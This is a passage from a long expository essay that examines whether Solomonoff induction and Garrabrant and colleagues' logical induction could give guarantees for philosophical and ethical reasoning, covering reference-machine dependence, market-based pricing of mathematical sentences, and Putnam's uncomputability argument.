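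A commenter on *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* similarly suggests requiring each program to output the theories we already accept as well as the new one. A new theory that shares concepts with accepted theories then needs little extra code. Suppose that defining luck takes 60 bits, and that using the definition afterwards takes 10. If only epistemologists needed the concept, B would have to include the whole definition, and A would lead by more than 10^16 to 1. But people also need the concept of luck for gambling, statistics and the law. A program that covers all of these already contains the definition, so excluding luck adds only 10 bits to B.

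This seems to me the best reply, because it limits the damage a strange language can do. A language that makes one theory artificially short will usually make others long, and the program has to cover them all. The reply works less well where people disagree about what they already know. Physicists with rival theories of dark matter accept the same chemistry and calculus, but Williamson might count the concept of knowledge as background when his opponents might not. A utilitarian and a Kantian would disagree about which moral principles to build in. Another commenter would start from theories that "have served us well", such as Newton's and Maxwell's, but philosophers would struggle to agree on such a list.

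### Looking for a natural machine

Every language has some bias. The same commenter thinks that English makes explanations in terms of minds too easy, and that Turing machines favour worlds made of discrete steps over worlds of continuous fields, such as the one Maxwell's equations describe. Still, some languages look more natural than others, and a good test of naturalness would remove much of the problem.

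One proposal counts a machine as natural if it has a short translator on a machine that everyone accepts. This test rules out the most crudely rigged machines. Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (2010) gives an example based on a string of a million random bits. An ordinary machine produces that string from random input with a probability of about 2^(−1,000,000). A rigged machine prints the string when its input is 0 and treats any input beginning with 1 as a program for the ordinary machine. The rigged machine is universal, and it produces the string with a probability of more than 1/2. Someone could build a whole moral theory into a machine the same way, and the programs for every other theory would be only one bit longer. But a translator that lets the ordinary machine imitate the rigged one must contain the entire million-bit string, so the rigged machine fails the test.

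Critics call the proposal circular because people would first have to agree on the standard machine. Calling that machine natural by comparison with another only repeats the problem. *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* asks for a concept of complexity with no free parameter, which the translator test doesn't supply. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) likewise objects that the choice just moves to the reference machine. Defenders reply that the rigged machines are pathological, that any intuitively natural machine gives similar results, and that having some fixed standard matters more than having the best one. That reply is fair for physics, but in the two-machine example the machines differ by only 10 bits for each theory, and both sets of basic concepts have reputable supporters.

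Müller tried to avoid choosing a standard machine. If unnatural machines are hard to simulate, how easily machines simulate one another might show which are natural. He imagines a random walk among all the universal machines. After reading one random bit, a machine behaves from then on like some other machine, or like itself, and the walk moves to that machine, avoiding any that aren't universal. If the walk settled into a pattern, the fraction of time it spent at each machine would be that machine's natural probability. Averaging the machines' priors, weighted by these probabilities, would give a prior that doesn't depend on anyone's choice of machine.

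But the random walk between machines doesn't settle. Müller constructs an endless chain of machines, which he compares to a computer virus. Each machine imitates the next with a probability that rapidly approaches 1, so the walk can follow the chain and never return. A commenter on *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* noticed that a similar idea amounted to such a random walk, but couldn't tell whether it would settle.

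Müller also gives a reason that doesn't depend on the chain. If the strings that machines print are relabelled in any computable way, the relabelled machines imitate one another exactly as the originals do. A probability based only on imitation must therefore be the same for a machine and all its relabelled copies. But there are infinitely many copies, and infinitely many equal positive numbers can't add up to 1. He argues that every other attempt to remove the dependence on a machine will fail because of the same ambiguity.

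Goodman's "grue" is a relabelling, and so is machine 2's "knowledge". Müller's argument allows a preference for some labels over others, but the preference has to come from something other than the mathematics of machines. Restricting the walk to a suitable set of machines can make it settle, so philosophers could agree on a few languages and calculate from there. But a relabelled version of their set would pass every mathematical test just as well.

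### Using the brain, or an average

In December 2018, a LessWrong user asked whether the human brain is a valid choice of universal machine. The idea isn't absurd, because a person with enough paper and patience can carry out any program. Choosing the brain would make "simple" mean what people find simple.

Using the human brain as the reference machine would give people's biases a formal role. Many people find it natural to explain thunder as the anger of a god, and a program for an angry god might well be short in the brain's own language, while a program for Maxwell's equations would have to spell everything out. In philosophy, the judgements about cases that serve as evidence also come from human brains. If people have a mistaken tendency to see minds everywhere, it would affect both the evidence and the prior, so the prior couldn't correct it. The brain is a better choice for ethics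 if ethics is about what human beings would endorse on reflection, but somebody would still have to decide whose brain to use.

Averaging over machines avoids relying entirely on one. If we give equal credence to the two machines in the table, A and B each have a weight equal to the average of 2^(−20) and 2^(−30). The prior odds are then even, and the judgements favour B by 81 to 1. If we are instead 99% confident in machine 1, the prior odds favour A by about 90 to 1, and the judgements make the odds roughly even. Either result seems more sensible than odds of 83,000 to 1.

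The prior now depends on our credences in the machines, as it depended before on the choice of machine. There are infinitely many machines, so the credences can't all be equal, and giving more credence to machines with shorter descriptions requires another machine to measure the descriptions. Averaging also gives a lot of influence to machines that build in a theory. Suppose we are almost certain of machine 1, but give a credence of one in a million to a machine with a one-bit program for B. That machine alone gives B about half as much weight as A gets from machine 1, and after the twenty judgements the odds are about 43 to 1 in favour of B.

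### Does the prior justify preferring simple theories?

Even if everyone agreed on a machine, we could still ask why shorter programs deserve more weight. Sterkenburg argued in 2016, and again in his 2026 survey, that Solomonoff's theory doesn't provide a reason, since dominance is what makes the method predict well.

Sterkenburg also relies on a theorem about the choice of machine. In Levin's framework, changing the universal machine yields exactly the priors that we can get by keeping the list of hypotheses and giving them any other computable weights. So someone who wants to favour an elaborate theological system can either raise its weight or switch to a machine on which the system is short, and both methods lead to the same kind of prior. He adds that every predictor corresponds to some way of measuring length, with probability p corresponding to −log₂ p bits. Every predictor therefore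 favours what is simple by some measure, so the advice to prefer simple theories excludes nothing until somebody specifies which measures are legitimate.

Solomonoff's picture of a machine reading coin flips doesn't help, because *A Generalized Characterization of Algorithmic Probability* (Sterkenburg, 2017) proves that a biased coin gives the same class of priors as a fair coin, over all the machines compatible with it. If the coin comes up 1 nine times out of ten, a program of ten ones turns up with probability 0.35 and the much shorter program 000 with probability 0.001, so short programs no longer have the advantage.

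Even on a single machine, the prior can be set in more than one way. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* weights a hypothesis by the probability that random code produces it, so all its programs count, not only the shortest. Suppose one theory has a single 10-bit program, while its rival has eight programs of 12 bits each. Counting only the shortest programs favours the first theory by 4 to 1, but counting all of them favours the rival by 2 to 1, because 8/4096 is twice 1/1024. Perhaps a philosophical theory that people can reach from many starting points deserves some credit for that, separate from any credit for brevity.

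Advocates have two answers. The first is that total probability is finite but there are infinitely many complicated theories, so weights must eventually fall as theories get longer. This is correct on every machine. But as a speaker in Yudkowsky's dialogue objects, any way of counting complications would support the same conclusion, even counting wheels and gears. The argument also doesn't settle which of two particular theories is more probable. Most million-bit theories must have tiny weights, but a 30-bit theory could still be more probable than a 20-bit one.

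The other answer appeals to how the world works. If computable processes produce what we observe, then simple processes should produce patterns more often than complicated ones do. In a dialogue in *Understanding and justifying Solomonoff induction*, a sceptic asks why the world should work like the machine we happened to choose. It might be more like a peculiar machine that, after printing a 0, usually prints a huge number of 1s. We could reply that simple theories, by roughly our own measure, have a good record in physics, but this is ordinary inductive evidence about one subject. Sterkenburg advises asking what kind of situation a bias suits, and ethics and metaphysics may not be like physics.

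### Simplicity in metaphysics and ethics

A conjunction can't be more probable than either of its parts, so "there are tables and there are numbers" is at most as probable as "there are tables". This is a reason to say nothing about numbers, but not to deny that they exist, as nominalists do, because "there are tables and there are no numbers" is also a conjunction.

Metaphysicians often call a theory simple because it posits few kinds of things, which program length doesn't measure. Hartry Field's number-free version of Newton's theory takes longer to write than the usual one. Judging by length therefore seems to favor the platonist, even though the nominalist posits fewer kinds of things. Using the universal prior here would take a side in the dispute without giving a reason.

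The best case for the prior in metaphysics is an idle addition to a theory, such as the presentist's claim that one observer's undetectable "now" is the real one. If this takes 10 extra bits, the prior puts the odds at 1024 to 1 against it, and no evidence can change them. Many physicists have roughly that attitude, and it's good to have a principle that explains it. But a Turing machine works one step at a time, so a program that simulates a relativistic universe on it has to calculate events in some order. Arguably, the program needs no extra bits to treat one observer's time as that order. The presentist's addition might then add nothing to the program's length, because of how Turing machines work and not because of anything we know about time.

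In ethics, the strongest reason to prefer simple theories is that a flexible theory will fit our mistaken judgements too. A short principle also gives an answer in new cases, while a list of past verdicts does not. Both considerations favour some limit on complexity, but neither shows that the limit should be tight or that the moral truth is short.

W. D. Ross thought in 1930 that we have several basic duties, such as keeping promises and making up for harm, and that fitting the facts matters more than reaching a simple theory quickly. If morality depends on what human beings care about, he is probably right to expect a long list, since there is no reason to expect evolution and history to have given us values that are easy to write down. If moral truths are independent of us, it's hard to see why a shorter moral theory should be more likely to be true. The argument from the world needs a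 process that produces our observations, which in ethics are people's judgements. Those judgements come from a mixture of biology, upbringing and argument. So the prior would favour a short account of how people come to judge as they do, and a moral theory would gain from this only if its truth helped to explain the judgements.

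## What kind of guarantee philosophy could have

Dominance, the inequality behind the regret bound, limits the harm a poor prior can do in Solomonoff induction. Dominance also holds in philosophy if the hypotheses are whole methods of answering questions. If the mixture gives a weight of one in a thousand to a method that argues as Kant did, then it gives any list of answers at least a thousandth of the probability that the Kantian method gives it. This is true even if nobody knows which answers are correct.

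A guarantee of success also requires a way to score predictions. Sterkenburg defines the loss as how bad a prediction is given the actual outcome, and the regret bound compares the total losses of two methods. Until an outcome arrives, every method's total loss is zero, and so is the mixture's regret. The bound of about 10 bits against the Kantian method then holds trivially.

### Scoring without answers

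The regret bound holds for every sequence, including the sequence of true answers to philosophical questions, if such answers exist. But the bound assumes that the mixture receives each answer before predicting the next, so it doesn't apply if nobody ever learns the answers.

Suppose there are a hundred yes-or-no questions. Method A always gives the true answer a probability of 0.9, method B always gives it 0.1, and a mixture of the two starts with equal weights. If somebody announces each answer before asking the next question, the mixture soon gives A most of the weight. Over the hundred questions, A has a total log loss of 15.2 bits, and the mixture loses at most 1 bit more. If nobody announces the answers, the weights stay equal. The mixture then gives every true answer a probability of one half and loses 100 bits, 84.8 more than A.

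In general, if the mixture never receives the answers, its regret relative to a rival with weight w can reach −log₂ w bits on every question, instead of −log₂ w bits in total. The constant bound holds only for the list as a whole. The mixture still gives the complete set of true answers at least half the probability that A gives it, but this is little help to someone who wants to know what to think about one of the questions.

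If the first ten answers become known, the odds for A over B reach 9^10, or about 3.5 billion to 1, and the mixture follows A on the other ninety. As before, though, success on questions that people can check may not carry over to the rest.

Even when no answers arrive, dominance sets a lower bound on the mixture's probabilities. If the Kantian method gives some answer a probability of 0.9, the mixture can't give it less than 0.0009. This guarantees some open-mindedness, but not accuracy.

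Mathematicians are in a similar position with an unproved conjecture. No sensory observation settles it, and a proof may take centuries or never come. But mathematicians eventually settle many conjectures, and this is enough for a different kind of guarantee.

### Prices on mathematical sentences

In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues tried to define good reasoning about mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. They call their method a Solomonoff-style approach. It is still a standard reference. For example, *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, presents it as one answer to how an agent should assign probabilities to such statements.

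Ordinary probability theory can't answer that question. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that fact follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it. Under the laws of probability, a statement can't be more probable than anything it implies. A perfect Bayesian must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, even without calculating it.

Garrabrant and colleagues list seventeen properties that people have wanted from a reasoner without this omniscience, but no reasoner can have them all. For example, a computable method whose probabilities become logically consistent in the limit can't also become certain of every true generalization as it sees more instances. They therefore impose one condition, that the reasoner not be exploitable in practice, and prove that any computable reasoner that meets it has ten of the other properties.

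The condition describes a market. On each day n, the reasoner publishes a price between $0 and $1 for a share in each sentence of a formal language, such as the language of Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for the whole numbers). A share is worth $1 if its sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents means a probability of 75%. The reasoner must buy and sell at these prices.

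The facts come from a deductive process, a computable procedure that produces a finite list of sentences each day. Sentences can be added to the list but never removed. In the standard example, the list for day n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. The process is like a community of mathematicians adding machine-checked proofs to a database.

The definition also needs a way to value shares in sentences that are still open. A *world* is an assignment of true or false to every sentence. It is plausible on day n if it respects the meanings of words such as "and", "or" and "not" and makes everything on that day's list true. The set of plausible worlds shrinks as the list grows. The definition values shares in each plausible world instead of by their actual outcomes, so nobody has to know which world is the real one.

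### Traders and exploitation

A trader is a program that places orders in the market each day. It can use the whole history of prices, but it must produce its orders for day n in time polynomial in n. Garrabrant and colleagues call such a program efficiently computable. Its orders must also vary continuously with the prices, so a tiny change in price can't make it switch abruptly from buying to selling.

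The continuity rule deals with paradoxes, such as the sentence "my price today is below 50 cents". At 40 cents the sentence is true and worth $1, and at 60 cents it is false and worth nothing. A trader that could buy at any price under 50 cents and sell at any other price would make money every day. A continuous trader has to pass through a price at which it does neither. With one such sentence for each day, the market's price for them then settles at 50 cents.

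A trader's net worth in a given world is its cash plus the value of its shares in that world. A trader exploits the market if its net worth, over all days and all the worlds plausible on each day, has a lower limit but no upper limit.

Suppose the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, a trader buys one share a day, and the theorem appears on the list on day 10. Until then, the trader has at most $4.50 at risk. From day 10 on, every share is worth $1 in every plausible world, and the trader gains 50 cents a day forever.

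Traders can also profit from sentences that nobody ever proves. Suppose the axioms prove "A or B" but prove neither A nor B. A trader buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents, for $5 in all. Once "A or B" is on the list, at least one of them is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least $10.

The *logical induction criterion* is that no efficiently computable trader exploits the market, and a market that meets it is a *logical inductor*. The criterion relaxes the standard in an argument that Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti gave for the laws of probability. They showed that somebody whose probabilities break those laws will accept a set of bets, known as a Dutch book, that loses money whatever happens. But a bookmaker can also build a Dutch book from a single logical fact that the other person doesn't know, so only a logically omniscient person would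 be safe. The criterion limits the bookmakers to efficient programs, so a computable reasoner can meet it.

### How an algorithm meets the criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process, by building one in three steps.

"Logical Induction" starts by numbering all the efficiently computable traders. It does this by pairing every program with every polynomial time limit and treating a program that runs out of time as placing no order. Trader k joins the market on day k, so the algorithm handles only finitely many traders at once. Adding new strategies over time is closer to how philosophers come by new ideas than Solomonoff's mixture, which includes every hypothesis from the start.

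In the next step, each trader gets a budget. For every whole number of dollars b, the algorithm runs a copy of the trader whose orders it scales down whenever they could take its losses past b in some plausible world. It then combines all the copies into one large firm, giving the copy of trader k with budget b the weight 2^(−k−b). On every day and in every plausible world,

worth of the firm ≥ 2^(−k−b) × worth of trader k with budget b − 2

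This is another case of dominance, with traders in place of hypotheses. A trader's worth can be negative, unlike the terms in Solomonoff's mixture, but the budgets limit the firm's total loss from all the other copies to $2. If any trader can exploit the market, the firm can too.

The last step sets prices at which the firm can't win. Suppose that only two traders care about a sentence. One thinks it is worth 90 cents, the other 30 cents, and each orders shares in proportion to the gap between its own figure and the price p. If their weights in the firm are 1/2 and 1/4, the firm's net order is

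1/2 × (0.9 − p) + 1/4 × (0.3 − p)

which is zero when p is 0.7. At 70 cents, the two orders cancel. The price is the average of the traders' opinions, each counted by its weight, just as the mixture's prediction is the average of its hypotheses' predictions.

For many sentences at once, the proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which states that any continuous map from a cube to itself leaves at least one point unchanged. The map raises each price by the number of shares the firm would buy and lowers it by the number the firm would sell, keeping it between $0 and $1. At prices the map leaves unchanged, the firm either places no order for a sentence, buys it at $1, or sells it at $0, so it can't gain in any world. A computer can find such prices only approximately, so the algorithm lets the firm gain up to 2^(−n) dollars on day n. These gains total less than $1 over all time, so neither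 the firm nor any trader in it exploits the market.

### What follows from the criterion

The proofs of the main theorems all show that if the market lacked some good property, a trader could make unlimited money from the defect.

The price of every sentence converges. Otherwise, some sentence's price would fall below, say, 40 cents and rise above 60 cents infinitely often, and a trader could make at least 20 cents each time by buying low and selling high.

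The limiting prices are also coherent, meaning they obey the laws of probability. Theorems have a price of 1 and refutable sentences a price of 0, and if two sentences can't both be true, the price of "one or the other" is the sum of their prices.

A reasoner can easily end up giving probability 1 to all the theorems and to nothing else, by starting every sentence at 0 and changing it to 1 when a proof turns up. The more impressive result is that, for any sequence of theorems that an efficient program can write down, the probability a logical inductor gives the nth theorem on day n approaches 1, however hard each theorem is to prove.

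For example, suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no single proof covers all its inputs. For each input n, the sentence "on input n the program outputs 0, 1 or 2" can be proved by running the program, which may take longer than the age of the universe. The market nevertheless learns to give the nth sentence a price near $1 by day n. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy's trust in Srinivasa Ramanujan, who produced formulas without proofs. Once Hardy had checked enough of them, he had reason to believe others that he couldn't yet prove.

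When there is no usable pattern, prices follow frequencies. If no efficient method predicts certain far-off digits of π, the market price of "this digit is a 7" settles at about 10 cents.

Even in mathematics, the accuracy of forecasts depends on learning earlier answers in time. Suppose a list of sentences is divided into blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1000 and so on, and all the sentences in a block are true if its own very distant digit of π is even and false if it is odd. Somebody who can't calculate the digits should give each sentence 50%. But after a block of a billion true sentences, about nine-tenths or more of the list so far is true, so the forecasts look far too low. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the average error shrinks to zero if an efficient program can work out how the earlier sentences turned out before the next forecast is due. For the list of blocks, they guarantee only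 that the forecasts match the frequency of truth from time to time.

Philosophical questions plausibly come in blocks like these. For example, the answer to whether consequences are all that matters in ethics would settle thousands of questions about particular cases, all in the same direction.

The theorems describe what happens eventually, and no computable formula bounds how long that takes. If one did, we could find out whether any given sentence is provable in Peano arithmetic by waiting the stated time and checking the sentence's price, but no procedure can decide this for every sentence.

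Logical induction also includes Solomonoff's kind of prediction. Add an endless supply of new symbols b₁, b₂, b₃ to the language, about which the axioms imply nothing, and read each one as "the nth bit of the data is 1". The limiting price of a sentence such as "b₁ and not b₂ and b₃" then acts as a probability for the data 101. Call the limiting price P∞, and let M be the universal semi-measure, Levin's version of Solomonoff's mixture. There is a constant C > 0 such that

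P∞(x) > C × M(x), for every finite sequence x

The limiting prices therefore dominate Solomonoff's mixture, and their total loss on any data exceeds the mixture's by at most log₂(1/C) bits. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) says that logical inductors perform universal empirical induction "given enough time to think".

The reverse inequality fails for every constant. The limiting prices give positive probability to the set of all complete, consistent ways of declaring each sentence of arithmetic true or false, while the universal semi-measure gives this set probability zero. If the universal semi-measure gave it positive probability, a program fed with coin flips could print one of its members with positive probability, and no program can do that. This argument doesn't apply to the limiting prices because they are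 only limit-computable, meaning that a program can approach them by revising its estimates but can never signal that it has finished.

### A test in place of a formula

Once we have chosen a reference machine and weights, Solomonoff's definition gives one exact probability for the next symbol. The logical induction criterion is a test that many reasoners can pass while assigning different probabilities. They may disagree for a long time, or forever about sentences that the axioms don't settle.

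In *My take on agent foundations*, Zhu argues that the criterion matters more than the algorithm, which is useful mainly because it shows that the criterion can be satisfied. Without the algorithm, the criterion would be another list of attractive properties that might contradict one another. Zhu expects a well-designed future AI to satisfy the criterion while looking very little like the algorithm.

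He also makes the stronger claim that meeting the criterion is both necessary and sufficient for avoiding "epistemic pits", his term for errors that a reasoner never escapes. He argues that a permanent error is a permanent pattern in the prices, which a trader could exploit for ever. If he is right, the vague question of whether a way of reasoning will get stuck becomes the precise question of whether it meets the criterion.

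Such a test would suit philosophy in one respect, because we could use it without agreeing on a list of philosophical hypotheses or a single prior. We could also apply it to a person, a community or a neural network without knowing how they form their opinions.

But we couldn't tell whether a reasoner meets the logical induction criterion by watching it. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing a market's prices on finitely many days doesn't affect whether it is a logical inductor. If somebody set all of a logical inductor's prices to zero on day 23, it would still be a logical inductor. So no finite record of a reasoner's opinions can show whether it passes, and the only way to know is to prove something about the process that produces the opinions. A commenter on Zhu's post thought that checking systems against the criterion was never the point, and that its value lies in a better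 understanding of what good reasoning is.

Dai's objection to Zhu, that research of this kind improves general rationality rather than philosophical competence, applies to the criterion too. He gave several ways someone could have one such ability without another. Someone could discover an algorithm for doing philosophy but be unable to run it efficiently. Philosophical competence could be several separate skills. And working out what rationality is doesn't motivate anyone to be rational. He imagined a robot with a simple fixed goal and a philosophy module connected only to a loudspeaker.

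Logical induction gives Dai's objection some support. Its market takes the deductive process as given, just as Solomonoff's mixture takes its data as given. A mathematician can reasonably work from fixed axioms, but much of philosophy consists of arguing about which axioms to accept.

### Sentences that nobody settles

Zhu's claim also depends on what counts as being stuck. The criterion measures a trader's gains in plausible worlds, so it can expose only errors that the deductive process eventually contradicts. Much weaker rules apply to sentences the process never settles.

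The price of an unsettled sentence can't converge to 0 or 1. Suppose no proof ever refutes a sentence, but its price sinks towards 0. A trader with $1 can spend 50 cents on a share once the price is below 50 cents, 25 cents on another once it is below 25 cents, and so on. The trader never spends more than $1, but its number of shares grows without limit. Since nothing refutes the sentence, it is true in some plausible world, where each share is worth $1. This trader would exploit the market, so the price can't converge to 0. A similar trader that sells shares rules out convergence to 1.

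Garrabrant and colleagues also show how far from 0 and 1 the limiting price must be. If the shortest program that prints the sentence is κ bits long (on a version of the machine that may keep running after it has printed the sentence), the price lies between

C × 2^(−κ) and 1 − C × 2^(−κ)

for some constant C. For a 30-bit sentence, the lower limit is C times about a billionth, so the price can be almost anything. This is the same sort of floor that dominance leaves when no answers arrive.

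Dai had hoped that a principled treatment of unproved mathematics might also work for the continuum hypothesis. Logical induction supports only part of that hope. For statements that the axioms settle, the market learns patterns long before the proofs are found. If the standard axioms of set theory are consistent, they neither prove nor refute the continuum hypothesis, so its limiting price is strictly between 0 and 1. The theorems about logical induction don't favour a price of 90% over one of 10%.

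The consistency of Peano arithmetic is an even clearer case. The market learns to assign a price near 1 to the claim that no contradiction has a proof of fewer than f(n) symbols, where f can be any computable function, however fast it grows. But the general statement "Peano arithmetic is consistent" can't be proved from the axioms if it is true, so its price never reaches 1 and need not even be high. The axioms can't rule out nonstandard numbers, which are larger than every ordinary number, and a proof of a contradiction might have such a number as its length.

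Most mathematicians would consider it a serious mistake to price the consistency of arithmetic at 10% forever, but no trader could make unlimited money from that mistake, so it isn't a pit by Zhu's definition. That may not matter much in mathematics, where many interesting questions do get proofs, but in philosophy the definition would exempt most of the errors that people worry about.

The rules of coherence still apply to unsettled sentences, and we can score coherence without waiting for any answers. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) does this for the credences of language models, using a one-off version of the betting test. It takes a finite set of propositions whose logical relations are known, and measures the largest profit that a trader could be sure of while buying and selling at most one share in total. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.6 to platonism about numbers and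 0.6 to its denial. A trader who sells half a share of each receives 60 cents and pays out 50 cents whichever is true, for a sure profit of 10 cents. A trader can also profit if the model gives the same proposition different probabilities when it is worded differently.

This is probably the easiest part of the guarantee to apply to philosophy, but opposite views can both get a perfect score. A model that gives platonism 0.99 and its denial 0.01 in every phrasing gets one, and so does a model with the two numbers swapped.

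### A deductive process for philosophy

To do better, philosophy would need something that steadily settles sentences. By definition, a deductive process need only be a computable list of sentences in a formal language, and we can add sentences to the list but never remove them.

Logic alone could supply some entries on the list, such as "if theory T is true, then so is X", because philosophers often prove that one claim follows from another. If the market prices T at 70 cents and X at 40 cents, a trader can sell a share of T, buy a share of X, and keep the 30 cents left over. Once the implication is on the list, the trader can't lose that money, because X pays out in every plausible world where T does. The trader can repeat this every day, so the gap can't last.

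Prices in a market of this kind would eventually be consistent with every implication that philosophers prove, unlike most people's opinions. But the criterion, like the laws of probability, doesn't determine whether the price of the premise or the price of the conclusion has to move. In the algorithm, that depends on which traders bet on the two sentences and how much money they have left.

We could settle T itself by adding a claim to the list whenever nearly all experts accept it. But philosophers change their minds, and a single retraction would make every possible market a logical inductor. Suppose the list had included "knowledge is justified true belief" in 1960 and its denial some years later. No world makes both sentences true, so there would be no plausible worlds once the denial was added. Exploitation depends only on a trader's worth in plausible worlds, so only its gains before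 then would count. Those gains are finite, so no trader would exploit the market, whatever the prices were.

Dai's account of philosophy in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* suggests that retractions are unavoidable. He points out that anyone can end a debate in mathematics by producing a proof, perhaps after a few more rounds to find and fix mistakes. In philosophy, there may be no fixed number of rounds of debate that is enough to settle every question. He compares philosophy to a kind of Turing machine, described by Jürgen Schmidhuber, that can edit its earlier output. The machine solves a problem if it makes finitely many edits and ends with the right answer, but nobody watching it can tell whether the latest edit was the last.

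We could avoid the contradiction by listing dated verdicts, such as "in 1960 most epistemologists accepted that knowledge is justified true belief". We would never have to remove such a sentence, and all the theorems would apply. But the market would then forecast what philosophers will accept, like a Solomonoff reasoner trained on their publications.

Another option is to bet on sentences about which verdict philosophers will eventually reach and never give up. This is closer to what we want to know, at least if long argument tends towards the truth. But a record of dated verdicts can never prove or refute such a sentence, because philosophers could always change their minds the following year. Its price would converge and would have to fit the prices of related sentences, but it could otherwise settle almost anywhere between 0 and 1.

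## Uncomputability and the role of approximations

The guarantees of Solomonoff induction apply to a predictor that no computer can run. The philosopher Hilary Putnam published the basic reason in 1963, while criticizing Rudolf Carnap's attempt to state formal rules for how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. Putnam wanted a universal rule of this kind to eventually detect every computable pattern, and he wanted people to be able to carry it out. He proved that no rule can meet both conditions.

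### Putnam's argument

Sterkenburg gives a short version of the proof. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence one symbol at a time, writing 0 if the predictor gives 1 a probability of at least 1/2, given the symbols so far, and writing 1 otherwise. This sequence is computable, because a program can print it by running the predictor and applying this rule. But the predictor never gives the actual next symbol a probability above 1/2, so it never converges on the right answers. The predictor's regret also grows without limit, because it loses at least one bit on every symbol while the program that prints the sequence loses nothing.

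The sequence that defeats Laplace's rule of succession has a 0 wherever the rule gives 1 a probability of at least 1/2, and a 1 everywhere else. The rule starts by giving 1 a probability of 1/2, so the first symbol is 0. It then gives 1 a probability of 1/3, so the second symbol is 1, which brings the probability back to 1/2. The pattern repeats, producing 01010101 and so on. Over those eight symbols, Laplace's rule has a total log loss of 9.3 bits, compared with 8 bits for always predicting 1/2.

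We could repair the rule by averaging it with a predictor that expects alternation. But the average is another computable predictor, so the same procedure produces a new sequence that defeats it. The argument also covers any method of answering yes-or-no philosophical questions that a computer could run. For each such method there is a computable list of answers that it would never learn to predict, even if somebody announced every answer after it had guessed. (Nothing in the argument suggests that the list would be the true one.)

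Solomonoff's mixture meets Putnam's first condition but not the second, because it is not computable. If it were, the sequence that always does the opposite of what the mixture predicts would also be computable, and would have some positive weight in the mixture, say 2^(−20). By dominance, the mixture would give every prefix of that sequence a probability of at least 2^(−20). But each symbol at least halves the prefix's probability, so the first 21 symbols would get at most 2^(−21), a contradiction.

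### Approaching a value from below

A computer can still approximate some of the mixture's values. To estimate M(x), the probability that random input makes the reference machine print a sequence beginning with x, we run all the programs in turns, a few steps at a time, and add 2^(−length) to a running total whenever a minimal program has printed x. The total never falls and approaches M(x) in the limit, so mathematicians call M semi-computable, or computable from below. But we never know how far the total still has to rise, because a program that has printed nothing for a billion steps may print x on the next one.

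Predictions are harder, because a prediction is the ratio M(x1)/M(x) and both totals are still rising. The toy machine from the first example shows what can go wrong. On that machine, 0110 prints 10101010 and so on forever, and 010 copies the rest of its input to the output. Let x be 10101010, and suppose that the copying programs finish first:

| What has happened so far | Estimate of M(x) | Estimate of M(x1) | Estimated probability that the next symbol is 1 |
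|---|---|---|---|
| The copying programs have finished | 1/2048 | 1/4096 | 0.5 |
| The alternating program has printed eight symbols | 129/2048 | 1/4096 | 0.004 |
| The alternating program has printed nine symbols | 129/2048 | 257/4096 | 0.996 |

Each total only rises, but the prediction drops almost to 0 before reaching its final value. On a real reference machine, nobody could be sure that the third row was the last. The mixture's predictions are therefore only limit-computable, like the limiting prices in logical induction. In *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, Leike and Hutter (2015) compare a procedure for approaching such values to an algorithm that we can stop at any time for a preliminary answer.

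They also proved that no procedure could approach the predictions from below. Sterkenburg's simpler proof assumes that one could and derives a contradiction. We try longer and longer runs of ones, improving all the estimates as we go, until the estimated probability of another 1 passes 1/2. This must happen eventually, because the mixture's predictions converge to the truth on every computable sequence, including one that continues with ones forever. Since the estimates never fall, the mixture's true probability of a 1 is then also above 1/2, and we write a 0. We then add ones until the estimate passes 1/2 again, write another 0, and repeat. The resulting sequence is computable, but the mixture puts the probability of a 1 above 1/2 before every 0, so its predictions never converge on this sequence.

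Sterkenburg points out that Putnam's argument also applies to limit-computable methods, since no limit-computable predictor can learn every limit-computable sequence. The argument therefore still applies if we take the natural step of accepting these methods as legitimate and looking for the best of them.

Leike and Hutter think that an ideal must at least be limit-computable, because a theory of learning is useless if no ordinary computer can approximate its answers. M includes an awkward contribution from programs that print a few symbols and then stop producing output, but removing it gives a definition that isn't limit-computable on some reference machines. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) shows that AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, isn't limit-computable by default either, but it becomes limit-computable if it can accept actions within a fixed margin of the best ones.

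### A machine that edits its answers

Dai compares philosophy to a machine that edits its own output, and so to computation in the limit. Schmidhuber describes this kind of machine, the general Turing machine, in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*. The Turing machines in Solomonoff's framework can only add symbols to the end of their output, but a general Turing machine can also overwrite earlier symbols and delete the last one. Its output converges if, for every n, there is a time after which the first n symbols never change.

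No ordinary Turing machine can determine, for every program, whether that program will ever stop. A general Turing machine can write 0, run the program, and change the 0 to 1 if the program stops. It reaches the right answer after at most one edit, but someone who has seen a 0 for a century still doesn't know whether it is final. *The Rise and Fall of the Church-Turing Thesis* credits the idea of computing in the limit to Mark Gold and Putnam.

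Philosophy resembles this. One reader of *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* notes that the definition of knowledge as justified true belief stood for 2300 years, so on Dai's picture Gettier's counterexamples were an edit after a very long pause. The hidden state in Dai's model of philosophical reasoning corresponds to the machine's internal tapes.

The comparison is weaker about the endpoint of the process. A formula defines the mixture's predictions, and a proof shows that the procedure converges to them, but philosophers have neither a formula for the right answers nor a proof that their debates will settle. The lack of a proof is serious, because Schmidhuber proves that even a general Turing machine can't determine, for every program, whether the program's output will converge.

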